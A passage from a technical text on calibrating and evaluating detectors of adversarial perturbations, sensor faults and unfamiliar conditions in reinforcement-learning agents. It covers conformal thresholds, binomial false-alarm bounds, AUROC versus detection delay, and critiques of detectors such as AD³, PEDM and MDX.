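The guarantee also lapses when someone retrains the policy or when the environment changes, because new episodes are then no longer exchangeable with the old ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) mentions operator behavior, hardware wear and sensor drift as possible causes of such changes. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions given to OpenVLA, a robot policy, and its success rate on one set of tasks fell from 85.6% to 47.6%. A threshold calibrated on the original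 wording would carry no guarantee for the reworded instructions, even though nobody attacked the robot.

Podolinsky and colleagues tested how well such guarantees hold when the task changes. On familiar tasks, both of their targets held in every run for which they could certify a threshold. On tasks absent from the calibration data, the false positive target held in 40–86% of certified runs, compared with 0–21% for the baseline methods. An operator therefore can't rely on the original bound after such a change and needs new calibration episodes.

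### Scores that rise and fall with time

If clean scores are higher at some times than at others, a single threshold for the whole episode can miss detectable attacks. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls the constant threshold simple but conservative.

Suppose that clean scores are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, and that their mean is 2 during the first 50 steps and 0 during the remaining 450. The threshold that limits alarms to 1% of clean episodes is then about 5.5, and those first 50 steps determine it almost entirely. An attack after step 50 that raises five scores by 4 would cause an alarm in about 28% of episodes. Subtracting the clean mean at each step would lower the threshold to about 4.1 and raise the detection rate to about 95% without changing the false positive rate.

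*SAFE* (2025) uses a time-varying threshold of this kind to detect robot failures. To build one, a tester can estimate the average clean score at each step from one group of clean episodes, then calibrate the largest departure from that average on another group. The bound still applies to the whole episode. But the method assumes that step 300 is roughly comparable across episodes, and the average becomes unreliable at later steps if few clean episodes last that long.

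### A guarantee based on single steps

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, applied conformal calibration to single steps and claimed a guaranteed true positive rate. Their detector looks for unfamiliar conditions, such as changed gravity or randomly perturbed actions, not for an attacker who alters observations. It uses five networks trained to reconstruct the next state from the current one. A large reconstruction error suggests that the agent rarely made that transition during training.

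For calibration, the detector collects the errors of all five networks over $M$ clean steps and sorts the $5M$ values from smallest to largest. The threshold is the value a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the list. The detector flags a new step if all five of its errors are at or above the threshold. Prashant and colleagues say this guarantees a true positive rate of $1-\delta$.

The detection guarantee doesn't follow, because the calibration data contain no abnormal transitions. The threshold is set so that a share $1-\delta$ of clean errors lies above it, so the promised detection rate is the rate at which a single network would flag clean steps. With $\delta = 0.05$, that rate is 95%. The network would also flag at least 95% of abnormal steps if their errors tended to be at least as large as clean ones, but so would a network whose errors carried no information about whether a step was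 abnormal. Requiring all five networks to agree reduces the share of clean steps flagged to 77% if the networks' errors are independent, but it can reduce detection in the same way. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false positive rate, which they intend the ensemble to reduce.

The detector was tested on 2,000 episodes in each of four simulated tasks. Half of the episodes took place in the unaltered environment, and each episode ended at the first detection. The detector's overall area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.759 for balancing a pole on a cart to 0.875 for a four-legged robot, and it was higher than that of all four rival detectors in every task. The scores evidently help distinguish altered episodes from unaltered ones, but the area under the curve doesn't give the false positive rate per episode at any particular threshold.

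The tester could recalibrate the method for whole episodes without retraining the networks. The method flags a step when the smallest of that step's five errors reaches the threshold, so the tester would record the smallest error at each step and keep the highest of these values from each clean episode. The conformal rule would then bound the chance of a false alarm in a clean episode, but it still wouldn't guarantee that the method detects attacks.

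### One year of correlated data

Sometimes there are hardly any separate clean episodes to calibrate on. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) attacked an agent that controls a building's battery in CityLearn, a simulator that replays recorded weather and electricity data. An episode covers one year in hourly steps. Running the simulator again adds little calibration data, because most of the observations come from the same recording.

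Broda-Milian and colleagues asked whether all the observations from an attacked episode, taken together, differed from clean ones, rather than trying to flag individual steps. They measured this difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two sets of samples. To find out how large this distance is without an attack, they had to divide one clean year into two comparable halves.

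Finding a suitable way to split the clean data was difficult. Comparing consecutive months, weeks or days often produced large distances and p-values below 0.05, as did comparing even hours with odd ones, because the test detected ordinary changes in weather and electricity use. Randomly assigning 12 hours of each day to each half worked, and repeating this 100 times gave a baseline range.

Their stealthy attack raised electricity consumption by nearly 10% but passed as clean, because the distance between the original and altered observations was smaller than any of the 100 baseline values. They did detect the attack when they compared the changes from one hour to the next. The test gave a probability of 0% that the clean and altered changes came from the same distribution, although 97.6% of the altered changes lay within the clean range.

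The day-by-day split helps judge whether an attack is statistically visible, but it does not give a usable alarm threshold. Both halves share the same days, so their weather is nearly the same. Broda-Milian and colleagues note that their test used the original observations for comparison, which a defender would not have. A defender would have to compare current observations with older ones, and clean periods differ from one another. Calibrating a threshold for real use would require many clean comparisons of the kind the defender will make, such as each January against earlier Januaries. If a whole year counts as one episode, a single clean year gives a conformal bound on the false positive rate no better than 1/2, even though it contains 8,760 hourly steps.

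### How AD³ sets its threshold

AD³, Tekgul and Marchal's detector for Atari agents, combines a pooled percentile with a window rule. Its model of normal play is a table of how often one action follows another, learned from 12 clean episodes. Tekgul and Marchal also tried action sequences of other lengths, but pairs worked best.

The agent then plays 24 more clean episodes. AD³ scores them as it would live play, leaves out the opening steps, pools the remaining divergences across episodes and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of them.

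A small example shows how the divergence behaves. Suppose that after "up", the agent normally chooses "up" 80% of the time, "stay" 15% and "down" 5%. Write these learned frequencies as $p(a)$ and those of the current episode as $q(a)$. One form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$D=\sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

If an attack changes the frequencies to 50%, 20% and 30%, the divergence is 0.36. But clean play can also produce a high value when there is little data. If "up" has occurred only five times, followed three times by "up", once by "stay" and once by "down", the divergence is 0.16. The divergence shrinks as the counts grow and the frequencies approach their usual values.

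The percentile, the window rule and the number of skipped steps differ by game and agent. The table shows most of these settings, along with the lowest precision and recall across five attacks. A2C and PPO, like DQN, are training algorithms.

| Game and agent | Percentile | Steps skipped | Scores needed for an alarm | Lowest precision | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, all three agents | 100 | 400 | 180 of 200 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
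| Freeway, DQN | 95 | 400 | 160 of 200 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Freeway, A2C | 100 | 400 | 200 of 200 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway, PPO | 90 | 200 | 180 of 200 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Breakout, DQN | 97 | 60 | 24 of 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Breakout, A2C | 100 | 60 | 32 of 40 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

In Pong, the threshold is the 100th percentile of the pooled scores, which is their maximum. This is also the highest of the 24 episode peaks, so both calibration methods give the same threshold. If Tekgul and Marchal had fixed the other settings in advance, the chance of even one crossing in a new clean episode would be at most 1/25. The chance of an alarm would be no higher, since an alarm needs 180 crossings.

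At lower percentiles, the share of clean calibration scores above the threshold no longer predicts the false alarm rate per episode. For the PPO agent in Freeway, 10% of these scores lie above the threshold, yet AD³ raised no false alarms in the test. For the DQN agent in Breakout, only 3% do, and false alarms were common.

### Why AD³ fails in Freeway and Breakout

In the game Freeway, AD³ missed attacks in three settings. Recall was 0.8 for the DQN agent under FGSM. For the PPO agent, it was 0.5 under OSFW, which computes one perturbation from the opening steps of an episode and adds it to the rest, and 0.6 under OSFW(U), which computes the perturbation in advance. Tekgul and Marchal explain that AD³ missed these attacks because they changed few of the agent's actions, only 20–30% in some episodes.

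The divergence falls faster than the share of changed actions. If the attack in the example above produced its unusual frequencies in only a quarter of the steps, the combined frequencies would be about 72%, 16% and 11%. The divergence would fall from 0.36 to 0.03, less than a tenth of its former value and well below the 0.16 that clean play produced with only five observations.

Tekgul and Marchal say that the PPO agent's average return remained high under OSFW(U). But in their separate test of the DQN agent in Freeway, FGSM of the same strength reduced the average return from 34 to 0. An attack can apparently ruin the agent's performance while leaving its action frequencies close enough to normal for AD³ to miss some episodes.

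Breakout has the opposite timing problem, because an attacked episode can end after only 112 steps. With the Pong settings, AD³ skips the first 400 steps and then needs 180 high scores, so it could never raise an alarm in so short a game. The Breakout settings skip only 60 steps, but by then the agent has taken too few actions for the frequencies to settle, so clean episodes also receive high scores.

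The window rule does little to prevent these false alarms. AD³ adds each new action to a table of all the episode's earlier actions, so its score changes slowly and tends to stay above the threshold after crossing it. If clean Breakout episodes had 1,000 scored steps each, 3% would be 30 steps per episode, probably concentrated near the start. The DQN agent's alarm rule requires only 24 high scores in a window of 40, so many clean episodes could trigger the alarm even if few clean steps cross the threshold.

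### Recovering the false positive rate

Tekgul and Marchal report precision and recall but no false positive rate. For the DQN agent in Breakout, precision was 0.7 and recall 1.0 against four of the five attacks, including FGSM. Against the fifth, OSFW(U), both were 0.2. For the PPO agent, precision was 0.8 and recall 1.0 against OSFW and two other attacks that use a precomputed perturbation.

The definitions of precision and recall give the false positive rate if the numbers of attacked and clean episodes are known:

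$$\text{False positive rate}=\text{recall}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times\frac{\text{attacked episodes}}{\text{clean episodes}}$$

With equal numbers of clean and adversarial samples, the FGSM result gives a false positive rate of $1.0 \times 0.3/0.7$, the 43% mentioned earlier. The rate depends heavily on the ratio of adversarial to clean samples, which the results table doesn't include.

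| Breakout result | Precision | Recall | False positive rate, equal numbers | False positive rate, ten clean per attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, four attacks | 0.7 | 1.0 | 43% | 4.3% |
| DQN, OSFW(U) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% | 8% |
| PPO, three attacks | 0.8 | 1.0 | 25% | 2.5% |

If seven of every ten test episodes were attacked, a detector that always raised the alarm would also have a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1.0. In their presentation slides, Tekgul and Marchal describe the false positive rate in Breakout as high for the DQN and PPO agents, which suggests that the true figures are closer to the equal-numbers column than to the last column.

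If there were as many clean episodes as attacked ones, the OSFW(U) result would mean that AD³ raised the alarm four times as often on the clean episodes. This could happen if attacked games end before an alarm can occur, while clean games last long enough to trigger one.

The Breakout results also can't all come from the same clean episodes. The caption gives ten episodes per result, and the recall values fit ten attacked episodes. For the DQN agent, one result has ten detected attacks and a precision of 0.7, which implies four or five false alarms, while another has two detected attacks and a precision of 0.2, which implies at least six. AD³ used the same threshold in both cases, so the clean episodes must have differed. With so few episodes, the number of false alarms can easily differ this much by chance.

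### Tuning on attacked episodes

AD³ computes its threshold from clean episodes, but Tekgul and Marchal used known attacks to choose the percentile, window and skipped steps. They searched a grid of settings and kept those with the best F1 score, which can't be computed without attacked episodes. They describe the search without mentioning separate episodes for it. If they also used the search episodes for the reported results, those results are probably too favorable. An operator facing an unknown attack couldn't choose settings this way.

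F1 also depends on the ratio of clean to attacked episodes in the test. Suppose that setting A catches every attack but raises an alarm in 43% of clean episodes, while setting B catches 60% of attacks and never raises a false alarm. With equal numbers of clean and attacked episodes, A has an F1 of 0.82 and B has 0.75, so the search would select A. With the same detection and false alarm rates but ten clean episodes for every attacked one, A's F1 falls to 0.32 and B's stays at 0.75.

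An operator could instead calibrate AD³ on clean episodes alone. They would first fix the number of skipped steps and the alarm rule, for example 180 scores above the threshold in a window of 200. For each of the 24 calibration episodes, they would find the lowest threshold that raises no alarm, then use the highest of these 24 values. The chance of an alarm in a new clean episode would be at most 4%, and the threshold would usually be lower than the highest single score, which makes attacks easier to detect. The operator would use attacked episodes only to measure the detection rate.

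## How many clean episodes a test needs, and which

After setting the threshold, the tester needs new clean episodes to measure how often the detector raises false alarms. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of episodes rather than the number of steps, because errors within an episode tend to cluster.

In lunar lander tests, Mittag and colleagues treated the later steps of clean episodes as faulty and found that the running-sum detector had an AUROC of 0.637, with a 95% interval from 0.528 to 0.738. If the roughly 10,000 steps in 20 such episodes had been independent, the interval would have been about nine times narrower.

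### What a perfect result proves

Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of $p$ per episode and the tester runs $n$ independent clean episodes. The probability of no alarms at all is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a quiet test would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a detector raises no alarms in ten clean episodes, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is 26%. A detector that interrupts a quarter of clean episodes would stay silent through all ten about 6% of the time, so ten episodes can't quite rule it out. One that interrupts a tenth of them would stay silent 35% of the time. The bound falls to 3% after 100 episodes without an alarm and below 1% after 299. For a large number $n$ of such episodes, it is close to $3/n$. Caulfield Curley and colleagues' football classifier raised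 no false alarms in 4,500 normal episodes, which puts its rate below 0.07% for the kicker and opponents tested.

The same calculation gives a lower bound on a detector's true positive rate, which is $0.05^{1/n}$ if it catches all $n$ attacked episodes. Catching ten out of ten supports only a rate above 74%, and AD³'s perfect recall in Pong supports no more than this for each attack. Catching nine out of ten supports a rate above 61%.

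A test can still succeed if the detector raises a few false alarms, but it then needs more clean episodes. The table gives the number needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate per episode is below a given limit.

| False alarms in the test | Below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

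The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans 299 episodes, sees one alarm and then extends the test to 473 has had two chances to pass, so the confidence is lower than 95%.

A good detector can also fail a test that is too small. If it raises a false alarm in 0.5% of clean episodes on average, it has only a 22% chance of raising none in 299 clean episodes. A larger test that allows several false alarms would give it a better chance of passing.

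Whether a detector passes also depends on how the tester calibrated its threshold. Setting the threshold at the highest of 99 calibration peaks limits the average false positive rate to 1%, but a detector calibrated this way will probably fail the 299-episode test. It passes only if the highest of all 398 peaks came from one of the 99 calibration episodes, which has a 99/398, or 25%, chance of happening. With 299 calibration episodes, the chance rises to 50%.

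Setting the threshold at the highest of 299 calibration peaks gives 95% confidence that the true false alarm rate is below 1%, without any further test. But this assumes that new episodes resemble the calibration episodes and that the software works as intended, and a separate test checks both assumptions.

### Resampling by episode

The binomial bound applies to yes-or-no results. For other measures, such as AUROC and average delay, a tester can use the bootstrap, which draws $n$ episodes at random with replacement from the $n$ test episodes and recalculates the measure. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results serves as a confidence interval. Each draw must take a whole episode, because drawing single steps would treat neighboring frames as separate evidence and make the interval much too narrow.

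The bootstrap fails when the test contains no false alarms. Every resample then also contains none, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even with only ten episodes. For ten episodes, the binomial bound correctly gives an upper limit of 26%.

To compare two detectors, the tester should run both on the same episodes and record the alarms without acting on them, since an intervention would change the rest of the episode. Suppose that in 300 clean episodes, detector A raises 12 alarms and detector B raises 5. Both fire in 4 episodes, only A in 8 and only B in 1. The 4 shared alarms don't help to show which detector is better. If the two were equally prone to false alarms, each of the other 9 would be equally likely to come from A or B, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur about 4% of the time. A test that ignored the pairing would give about 14%, which is much weaker evidence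 of a difference.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, show the benefit of pairing on a larger scale. Their detector had an average AUROC of 0.958 (95% interval 0.953–0.963), compared with 0.949 (0.944–0.953) for a version that ignores the agent's actions. The two intervals touch, but the paired difference was 0.010 (0.008–0.011), so the small advantage was very consistent.

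They trained ten agents in each of six environments, fitted the detectors separately for each agent, and resampled agents instead of episodes, because episodes played by one agent share its habits and its fitted detector. Hundreds of episodes with one agent can show that a detector works for that agent, but a claim about the detection method in general needs several agents. In an early trial with a single agent and no matching of scores by time step, the advantage from using actions appeared to be 0.09 instead of 0.010. Adding agents and matching scores may both have contributed to the drop.

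### Separate episodes for fitting, calibration and testing

For each agent, Mittag and colleagues recorded 30 clean episodes to fit the detectors, 20 to estimate the normal score at each time step, 20 to set the threshold and 20 for the final test. Each group used different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a simulation.

Overlap between the fitting and calibration episodes tends to make the threshold too low. If the calibration episodes also serve as the test, the choice of threshold determines the false alarm rate in advance. For example, a threshold set at the highest of 24 episodes' peak scores produces no false alarms on those episodes, even if the scores are pure noise.

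Splitting a recording by step instead of by episode also makes the fitting and test data overlap. Frame 200 might go into the fitting data and frame 201, almost identical, into the test data. Reusing a seed can cause the same overlap less visibly, because a deterministic agent in a deterministic simulator will repeat the episode exactly.

A tester can also spoil a separate test set by using it to choose between settings. Suppose ten settings each have an actual false positive rate of 5% per episode. Each has a 36% chance of raising no alarm in 20 clean episodes. If their errors were independent, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of the ten raised no alarm. In practice their errors overlap, so the chance is lower, but the chosen setting's measured rate will still tend to be below its actual rate. The tester should choose the setting on other episodes and run the final test once.

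### Clean play that repeats itself

All these bounds assume independent episodes, but some games produce very few. Mittag and colleagues collected clean episodes in two ways for their lunar lander tests, and both gave the same results because the simulator reproduced the same play.

Atari games are deterministic too unless the tester adds randomness. Testers often do this by making the agent wait a random number of frames, up to 30, at the start. If nothing else varies and the agent always picks the same action for the same input, there are only 30 possible episodes, so most episodes in a 299-episode test are copies. If the detector raises no alarm on any of the 30, its false positive rate on this set of starts is exactly zero, but the test provides almost no evidence about other starts.

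Repetition also affects the detector itself, because many detectors measure how far an observation lies from normal play, relative to how much normal play varies. Suppose the ball's position at a given moment has a standard deviation of 0.1 in a repetitive game, and the detector flags any step at which the ball is more than 0.45 from its average position. If the steps are independent and normally distributed, about 0.3% of 500-step episodes would contain a false alarm. If more varied starts raise the standard deviation to 1, the same detector would flag 65% of clean steps and raise a false alarm in practically every episode.

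A tester should vary the starting positions, opponents and random events as much as they will vary in deployment, and count only distinct episodes. It also helps to report how much clean play varied, such as the range of episode lengths and returns.

### Noise as large as the attack

Real cameras and sensors are noisy, so a tester needs to know whether a detector responds to attacks or to any change in the input. An easy control for FGSM is to choose the direction of each pixel's shift at random, so that every pixel still moves by $\epsilon$ but the change is no longer aimed at the policy. The control should alter the same steps as the attack. If the attacker adds one fixed pattern to every frame, the control should also use one fixed random pattern.

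Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 1% of unaltered episodes, 95% of attacked ones and 93% of those with random noise. It detects altered pixels very well but can hardly distinguish an attack from a noisy camera. A detector based on actions, such as AD³, may distinguish them better, because its score doesn't change when noise leaves the agent's actions unchanged.

MDX, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, has been through tests on several kinds of abnormal observation. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the preprint that introduced the approach, groups clean observations by the action that the agent chose and fits a normal distribution to each group. If $\mu_a$ is the mean for action $a$ and $\Sigma_a$ describes how the values vary together, the squared distance of an observation $x$ is

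$$D_a^2=(x-\mu_a)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_a^{-1}\,(x-\mu_a)$$

A difference counts for more if clean observations rarely vary in that direction. A robust version reduces the influence of outliers in the fitting data. The journal version, *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), adds conformal calibration, which doesn't assume normality.

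The preprint tests the detector on six Atari games with three kinds of abnormal observation: random noise, adversarial perturbations and frames from other games. For each kind, it reports the accuracy on single observations. This accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of clean observations left unflagged, so guessing would give 50%. An accuracy of 90% could mean that the detector catches 80% of abnormal observations and flags no clean ones, or that it catches all of them and flags 20% of clean ones. If one flagged step were enough to interrupt an episode, the second detector would interrupt almost every episode.

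The accuracies also don't establish whether MDX can distinguish attacks from noise. Each test compares one kind of abnormal observation with clean ones, and none compares attacks with noise. A detector that gave all three kinds of abnormal observation the same high score would be 100% accurate in every test, yet its AUROC for attacks against noise would be 0.5. Comparing the accuracy for attacks with the accuracy for noise doesn't answer the question either, because the preprint did not match their sizes, and a larger change may be easier to detect. This limits the use of the results as evidence of attack detection, since MDX is meant to flag all three kinds.

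### Sensor faults, new levels and updated policies

Sensor faults are harder to classify than noise because they often harm the agent. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) corrupted up to 20% of trained agents' sensor readings, choosing faults that would not make the agents fail immediately. Noise lowered the average return from 500 to 448 on the cart-pole task and from 3,297 to 2,172 for a four-legged robot. Sensors stuck at zero reduced the lunar lander's return from 214 to 124. Danesh and Fern count all these faults as anomalies to detect.

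Mittag and colleagues' tests also count noise and sensor dropout as anomalies. These can't harm the agent, because the researchers record a clean episode and alter the stored observations afterwards, so the agent never acts on the altered values. The tests would therefore count some of an attack detector's alarms as correct when an operator might regard them as false.

An unfamiliar level may look very different, for example because it has a new background color, without affecting the agent's performance. The tester can check this by comparing the agent's return on the new level with its usual return. If the two are similar, the level is harmless for this agent.

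A policy update can cause alarms even if the game stays the same. AD³ compares the agent's actions with those typical of the old policy, so an improved agent may look like an attacked one. The tester should run the updated policy with the old detector to see whether the detector needs refitting and, if it does, test the refitted detector on new episodes.

Ordinary play, noise, sensor faults, new levels and an updated policy each need their own sample. Showing that the false positive rate is below 5% in every condition takes at least 59 episodes per condition without a false alarm, or 295 in total. Showing that it is below 1% takes at least 1,495 in total.

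### Whether alarms on harmless novelty are false

By the definition used so far, an episode is clean if no attacker altered its observations, so an alarm caused by a new level or a faulty sensor is a false positive. One reason to count it this way is that the alarm is meant to signal an attack. An operator who responds by looking for an intruder or cutting off a data source will find no attacker, and may start to ignore alarms after enough of these.

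Anomaly detection has a different aim. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium et al., 2022) describes it as identifying data points that differ substantially from normality, so an alarm on a new level is correct even if the level is harmless. There is also a practical argument for counting such an alarm as correct. When it sounds, nobody yet knows whether the unfamiliar observation will cause harm, and the agent's training gives little assurance that it won't. An attacker might also try to make an attack look like an ordinary fault.

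Whether an alarm raised without an attack counts as false should depend on what happens next. If a fallback program takes control, an alarm about a failing sensor is useful because the agent may be about to fail. But this argument doesn't extend to every new level. Zhang and colleagues say that a system should raise an alert when it meets unfamiliar observations that it is "not equipped to handle". An agent that plays a new level as well as the old ones is evidently equipped to handle it, so interrupting it does harm and no good. If the detector is sold as detecting attacks, both kinds of alarm are false, although the operator may still be glad to learn about the failing sensor.

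Whichever definition the tester chooses, they should report results for different conditions separately. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary episodes and 80% of noisy ones. The same detector's combined rate is 8.9% if noisy episodes make up a tenth of the test, and 1.8% if they make up a hundredth. An operator with a noisy camera could not tell from either figure that four in five episodes will trigger an alarm.

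## Why a detector with good scores may stay silent or fire late

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss an attack or detect it too late, because AUROC measures only whether attacked steps tend to score higher than clean ones. To raise an alarm in time, the detector's scores must also exceed the threshold in use before the attack has done its harm. Testing on clean episodes shows only how often the detector raises false alarms.

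Suppose nearly all clean scores lie between 0 and 1, but one hard landing during calibration produced a score of 10. During an attack, every score lies between 2 and 5. AUROC is almost 1, because the attacked scores are above practically all the clean ones. But if the tester set the threshold at the highest clean score, 10, the detector raises no alarm during the attack.

### The best-ranked detector in OOD-RL-Bench

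Something similar happened in Mittag and colleagues' lunar lander tests. The agent, a DQN, steers with three engines and observes eight numbers, such as the lander's position, speed and tilt. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors on 30 clean episodes, then recorded 20 episodes for each of nine kinds of fault. Every fault begins at step 166 of 500, leaving 334 steps to detect it.

Five of the faults alter only the recorded observations. They add noise, set readings to zero, shuffle readings in time, shift all readings at once, or deliver them up to ten steps late. The other four act on the lander during the flight. One makes an engine command stick, and another multiplies every change in the lander's state by a constant factor. The remaining two also scale these changes, but one does so only when the main engine fires, and the other phases the scaling in over 200 steps.

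One of the detectors, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), learns how the lander should move. Haider and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and it has since served as the defender's detector in tests of attacks designed to be hard to detect. Several networks each take the current state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ and predict the next state as a normal distribution. PEDM draws sample predictions $\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}$, where $m$ numbers the network and $k$ the sample. The score is the squared distance from the observed next state to the nearest sample:

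$$z_t=\min_{m,k}\left\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}\right\rVert^2$$

It is high only if none of the samples comes close to what happened.

A simpler detector computes statistics such as means, variances and slopes over a sliding window of recent steps, and measures how far they are from their clean values. The table compares these two detectors with the other six. Delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first score above the threshold, averaged over all nine faults.

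| Detector | Mean matched-time AUROC | Mean delay, of 334 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 272 |
| Windowed features | 0.839 | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 262 |
| Running sum (CUSUM) | 0.495 | 146 |

PEDM has the highest AUROC and the longest delay, at 272 steps. Its threshold is the highest score on held-out clean steps, and many faulty steps score higher than clean ones without reaching it. Most of the other detectors set the threshold at a high percentile of clean scores, so part of the gap between PEDM's delay and the faster detector's 49 steps comes from the choice of threshold. The published tables don't give the share of clean episodes in which each detector raises an alarm, so readers can't tell how many more false alarms the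 faster detector raises.

PEDM ranks best of all eight detectors on four faults, yet it fires more than 100 steps later than the windowed detector on each of them:

| Fault | PEDM: AUROC | PEDM: delay | Windowed features: AUROC | Windowed features: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change in state scaled | 0.927 | 297 | 0.899 | 27 |
| Scaling phased in over 200 steps | 0.869 | 326 | 0.799 | 81 |
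| Late observations | 0.697 | 323 | 0.533 | 73 |
| Scaling only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 | 0.489 | 225 |

For the first fault, the windowed detector ranks almost as well as PEDM and fires 270 steps sooner. For the last fault, PEDM never fired in 20 episodes, so its detection rate is below 14% with 95% confidence.

The windowed detector's shorter delays on late observations and on the main-engine fault are weak evidence that it detects them, because its AUROC for both is close to 0.5 and many of its alarms there may be chance crossings of a low threshold. A detector that flagged 1% of steps at random would have a mean delay of about 96 steps, and one that flagged 5% would have a mean delay of 19. A short delay is evidence of detection only if the detector takes much longer to raise an alarm in clean episodes.

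These results show that AUROC and delay can rate the same detector very differently. But they come from one environment and one trained agent, and the faults were not optimized to evade a detector. An attacker would not add noise of a fixed size if a subtler change did the same damage, so the ranking of the detectors may not carry over to attacks.

### Comparing scores from the same steps

The AUROC values above use matched times because clean scores can drift during an episode. Each faulty episode is compared with the same steps of a clean episode that has the same random seed. The Lyapunov detector was the extreme case described earlier, where AUROC drops from 0.901 to 0.539 with matched times. It also scored highest in the null test, which treats the later steps of clean episodes as faulty.

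Five other detectors, including PEDM, scored between 0.64 and 0.68 in the null test. PEDM's AUROC drops from 0.935 to 0.874 with matched times. Drift can also make a detector look worse than it is. The kernel density detector scored 0.376 in the null test, which means its clean scores tend to fall as the episode goes on. Comparing late faulty steps with early clean ones therefore understates its performance.

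The benchmark also includes a cruder correction, which subtracts the null result from the raw AUROC and adds 0.5. This gives 0.589 for the Lyapunov detector, close to the matched value, but less than 0.80 for PEDM, well below the matched 0.874. The subtraction assumes that the effects of drift and of the fault simply add up, but they don't, because AUROC depends only on ranks. Comparing the same steps avoids this assumption.

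Comparing a faulty flight with its clean twin at the same times doesn't ensure that the lander is in the same situation in both. After a fault, the lander soon follows a different path, and a detector can respond to the path instead of the fault. The kernel density detector did best on the stuck engine command, with an AUROC of 0.919, because the lander ended up in unusual positions. Its mean delay for this fault was 45 steps. A detector of adversarial observations could get a high AUROC in the same way, by recognizing the unusual states that a successful attack leads to, but its alarm would then tend to come after some of the harm.

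### The false positive rate at 95% detection

Many studies report a false positive rate at 95% detection, which can be mistaken for the false positive rate of an alarm in use. The tester finds the threshold that 95% of the faulty steps reach, then calculates the share of clean steps above it. A detector that separates the two perfectly gets 0%, and one whose scores carry no information gets about 95%. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM has the lowest average, 37.8%, followed by the windowed detector at 38.4%.

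In use, PEDM sets its threshold at the highest score from held-out clean data, so it should flag very few clean steps. It also detects fewer than 95% of faulty steps, since it takes 272 steps on average to flag the first one. The reported false positive rate of 37.8% at 95% detection comes from a different threshold, which the tester can find only by looking at the faulty scores and which changes from fault to fault. Mittag and colleagues compute this rate separately for each episode before averaging, so no single threshold needs to produce the average.

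For one of the nine faults, a threshold on PEDM's scores could have flagged 95% of faulty steps and only 0.8% of fault-free ones. Yet PEDM's mean delay was at least 115 steps for every fault. Its scores would have allowed a faster alarm for this fault, but the threshold in use was too high.

The false positive rate at 95% detection is also calculated per step, and a low rate per step can still produce false alarms in most episodes. The kernel density detector's rate for the sudden shift of all readings was 0.6%. Over 334 clean steps with independent errors, that would cause a false alarm in 87% of episodes. But an alarm rule that needs only one flagged step doesn't have to catch 95% of faulty steps, so the tester could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms and still detect most episodes. The rate at 95% detection may therefore be lower or higher than the false positive rate per episode,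 and can't be used in its place.

### Silent episodes in an average delay

If a detector never fires after an attack begins, we know only that its delay is longer than the rest of the episode. Mittag and colleagues score such episodes as if the alarm had come at the final step, after 334 steps. This is better than leaving the episodes out, because it penalizes silence, but it combines late alarms and missed attacks in a single average.

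Suppose that a detector fires after 10 steps in 60% of attacked episodes and never fires in the rest. If 334 steps remain when the attack starts, the recorded average is

$$0.6\times 10+0.4\times 334\approx 140$$

No alarm came near step 140. If the episodes were longer, with 667 steps remaining, the average would be 273, even though the detector behaved the same way. Leaving out the silent episodes would give an average of 10 and hide the misses.

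The average delay limits the share of silent episodes, because delays can't be negative. If the average is 272 out of 334, at most 81% of the episodes (272/334) can have been silent. But the same average is also possible with an alarm in every episode. PEDM could therefore have missed anywhere from none to 81% of the faults, apart from the main-engine fault, which it missed every time.

The difference matters to operators because they have limited time to intervene. Suppose detector A always fires after 167 steps, while detector B fires immediately in half of the attacked episodes and never in the rest. Both have an average of 167. If the operator needs the alarm within 100 steps, B helps in half of the episodes and A helps in none. If 200 steps is soon enough, A helps in every episode and B still helps in half.

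A tester can show this by plotting the share of attacked episodes in which the detector raises an alarm within 10 steps, 50 steps, 100 steps and so on to the end. The same plot should include this share for clean episodes, counted from the same starting point. The two curves separate early if the detector is useful and are identical if it cannot tell attacked episodes from clean ones.

### How quickly a running sum can respond

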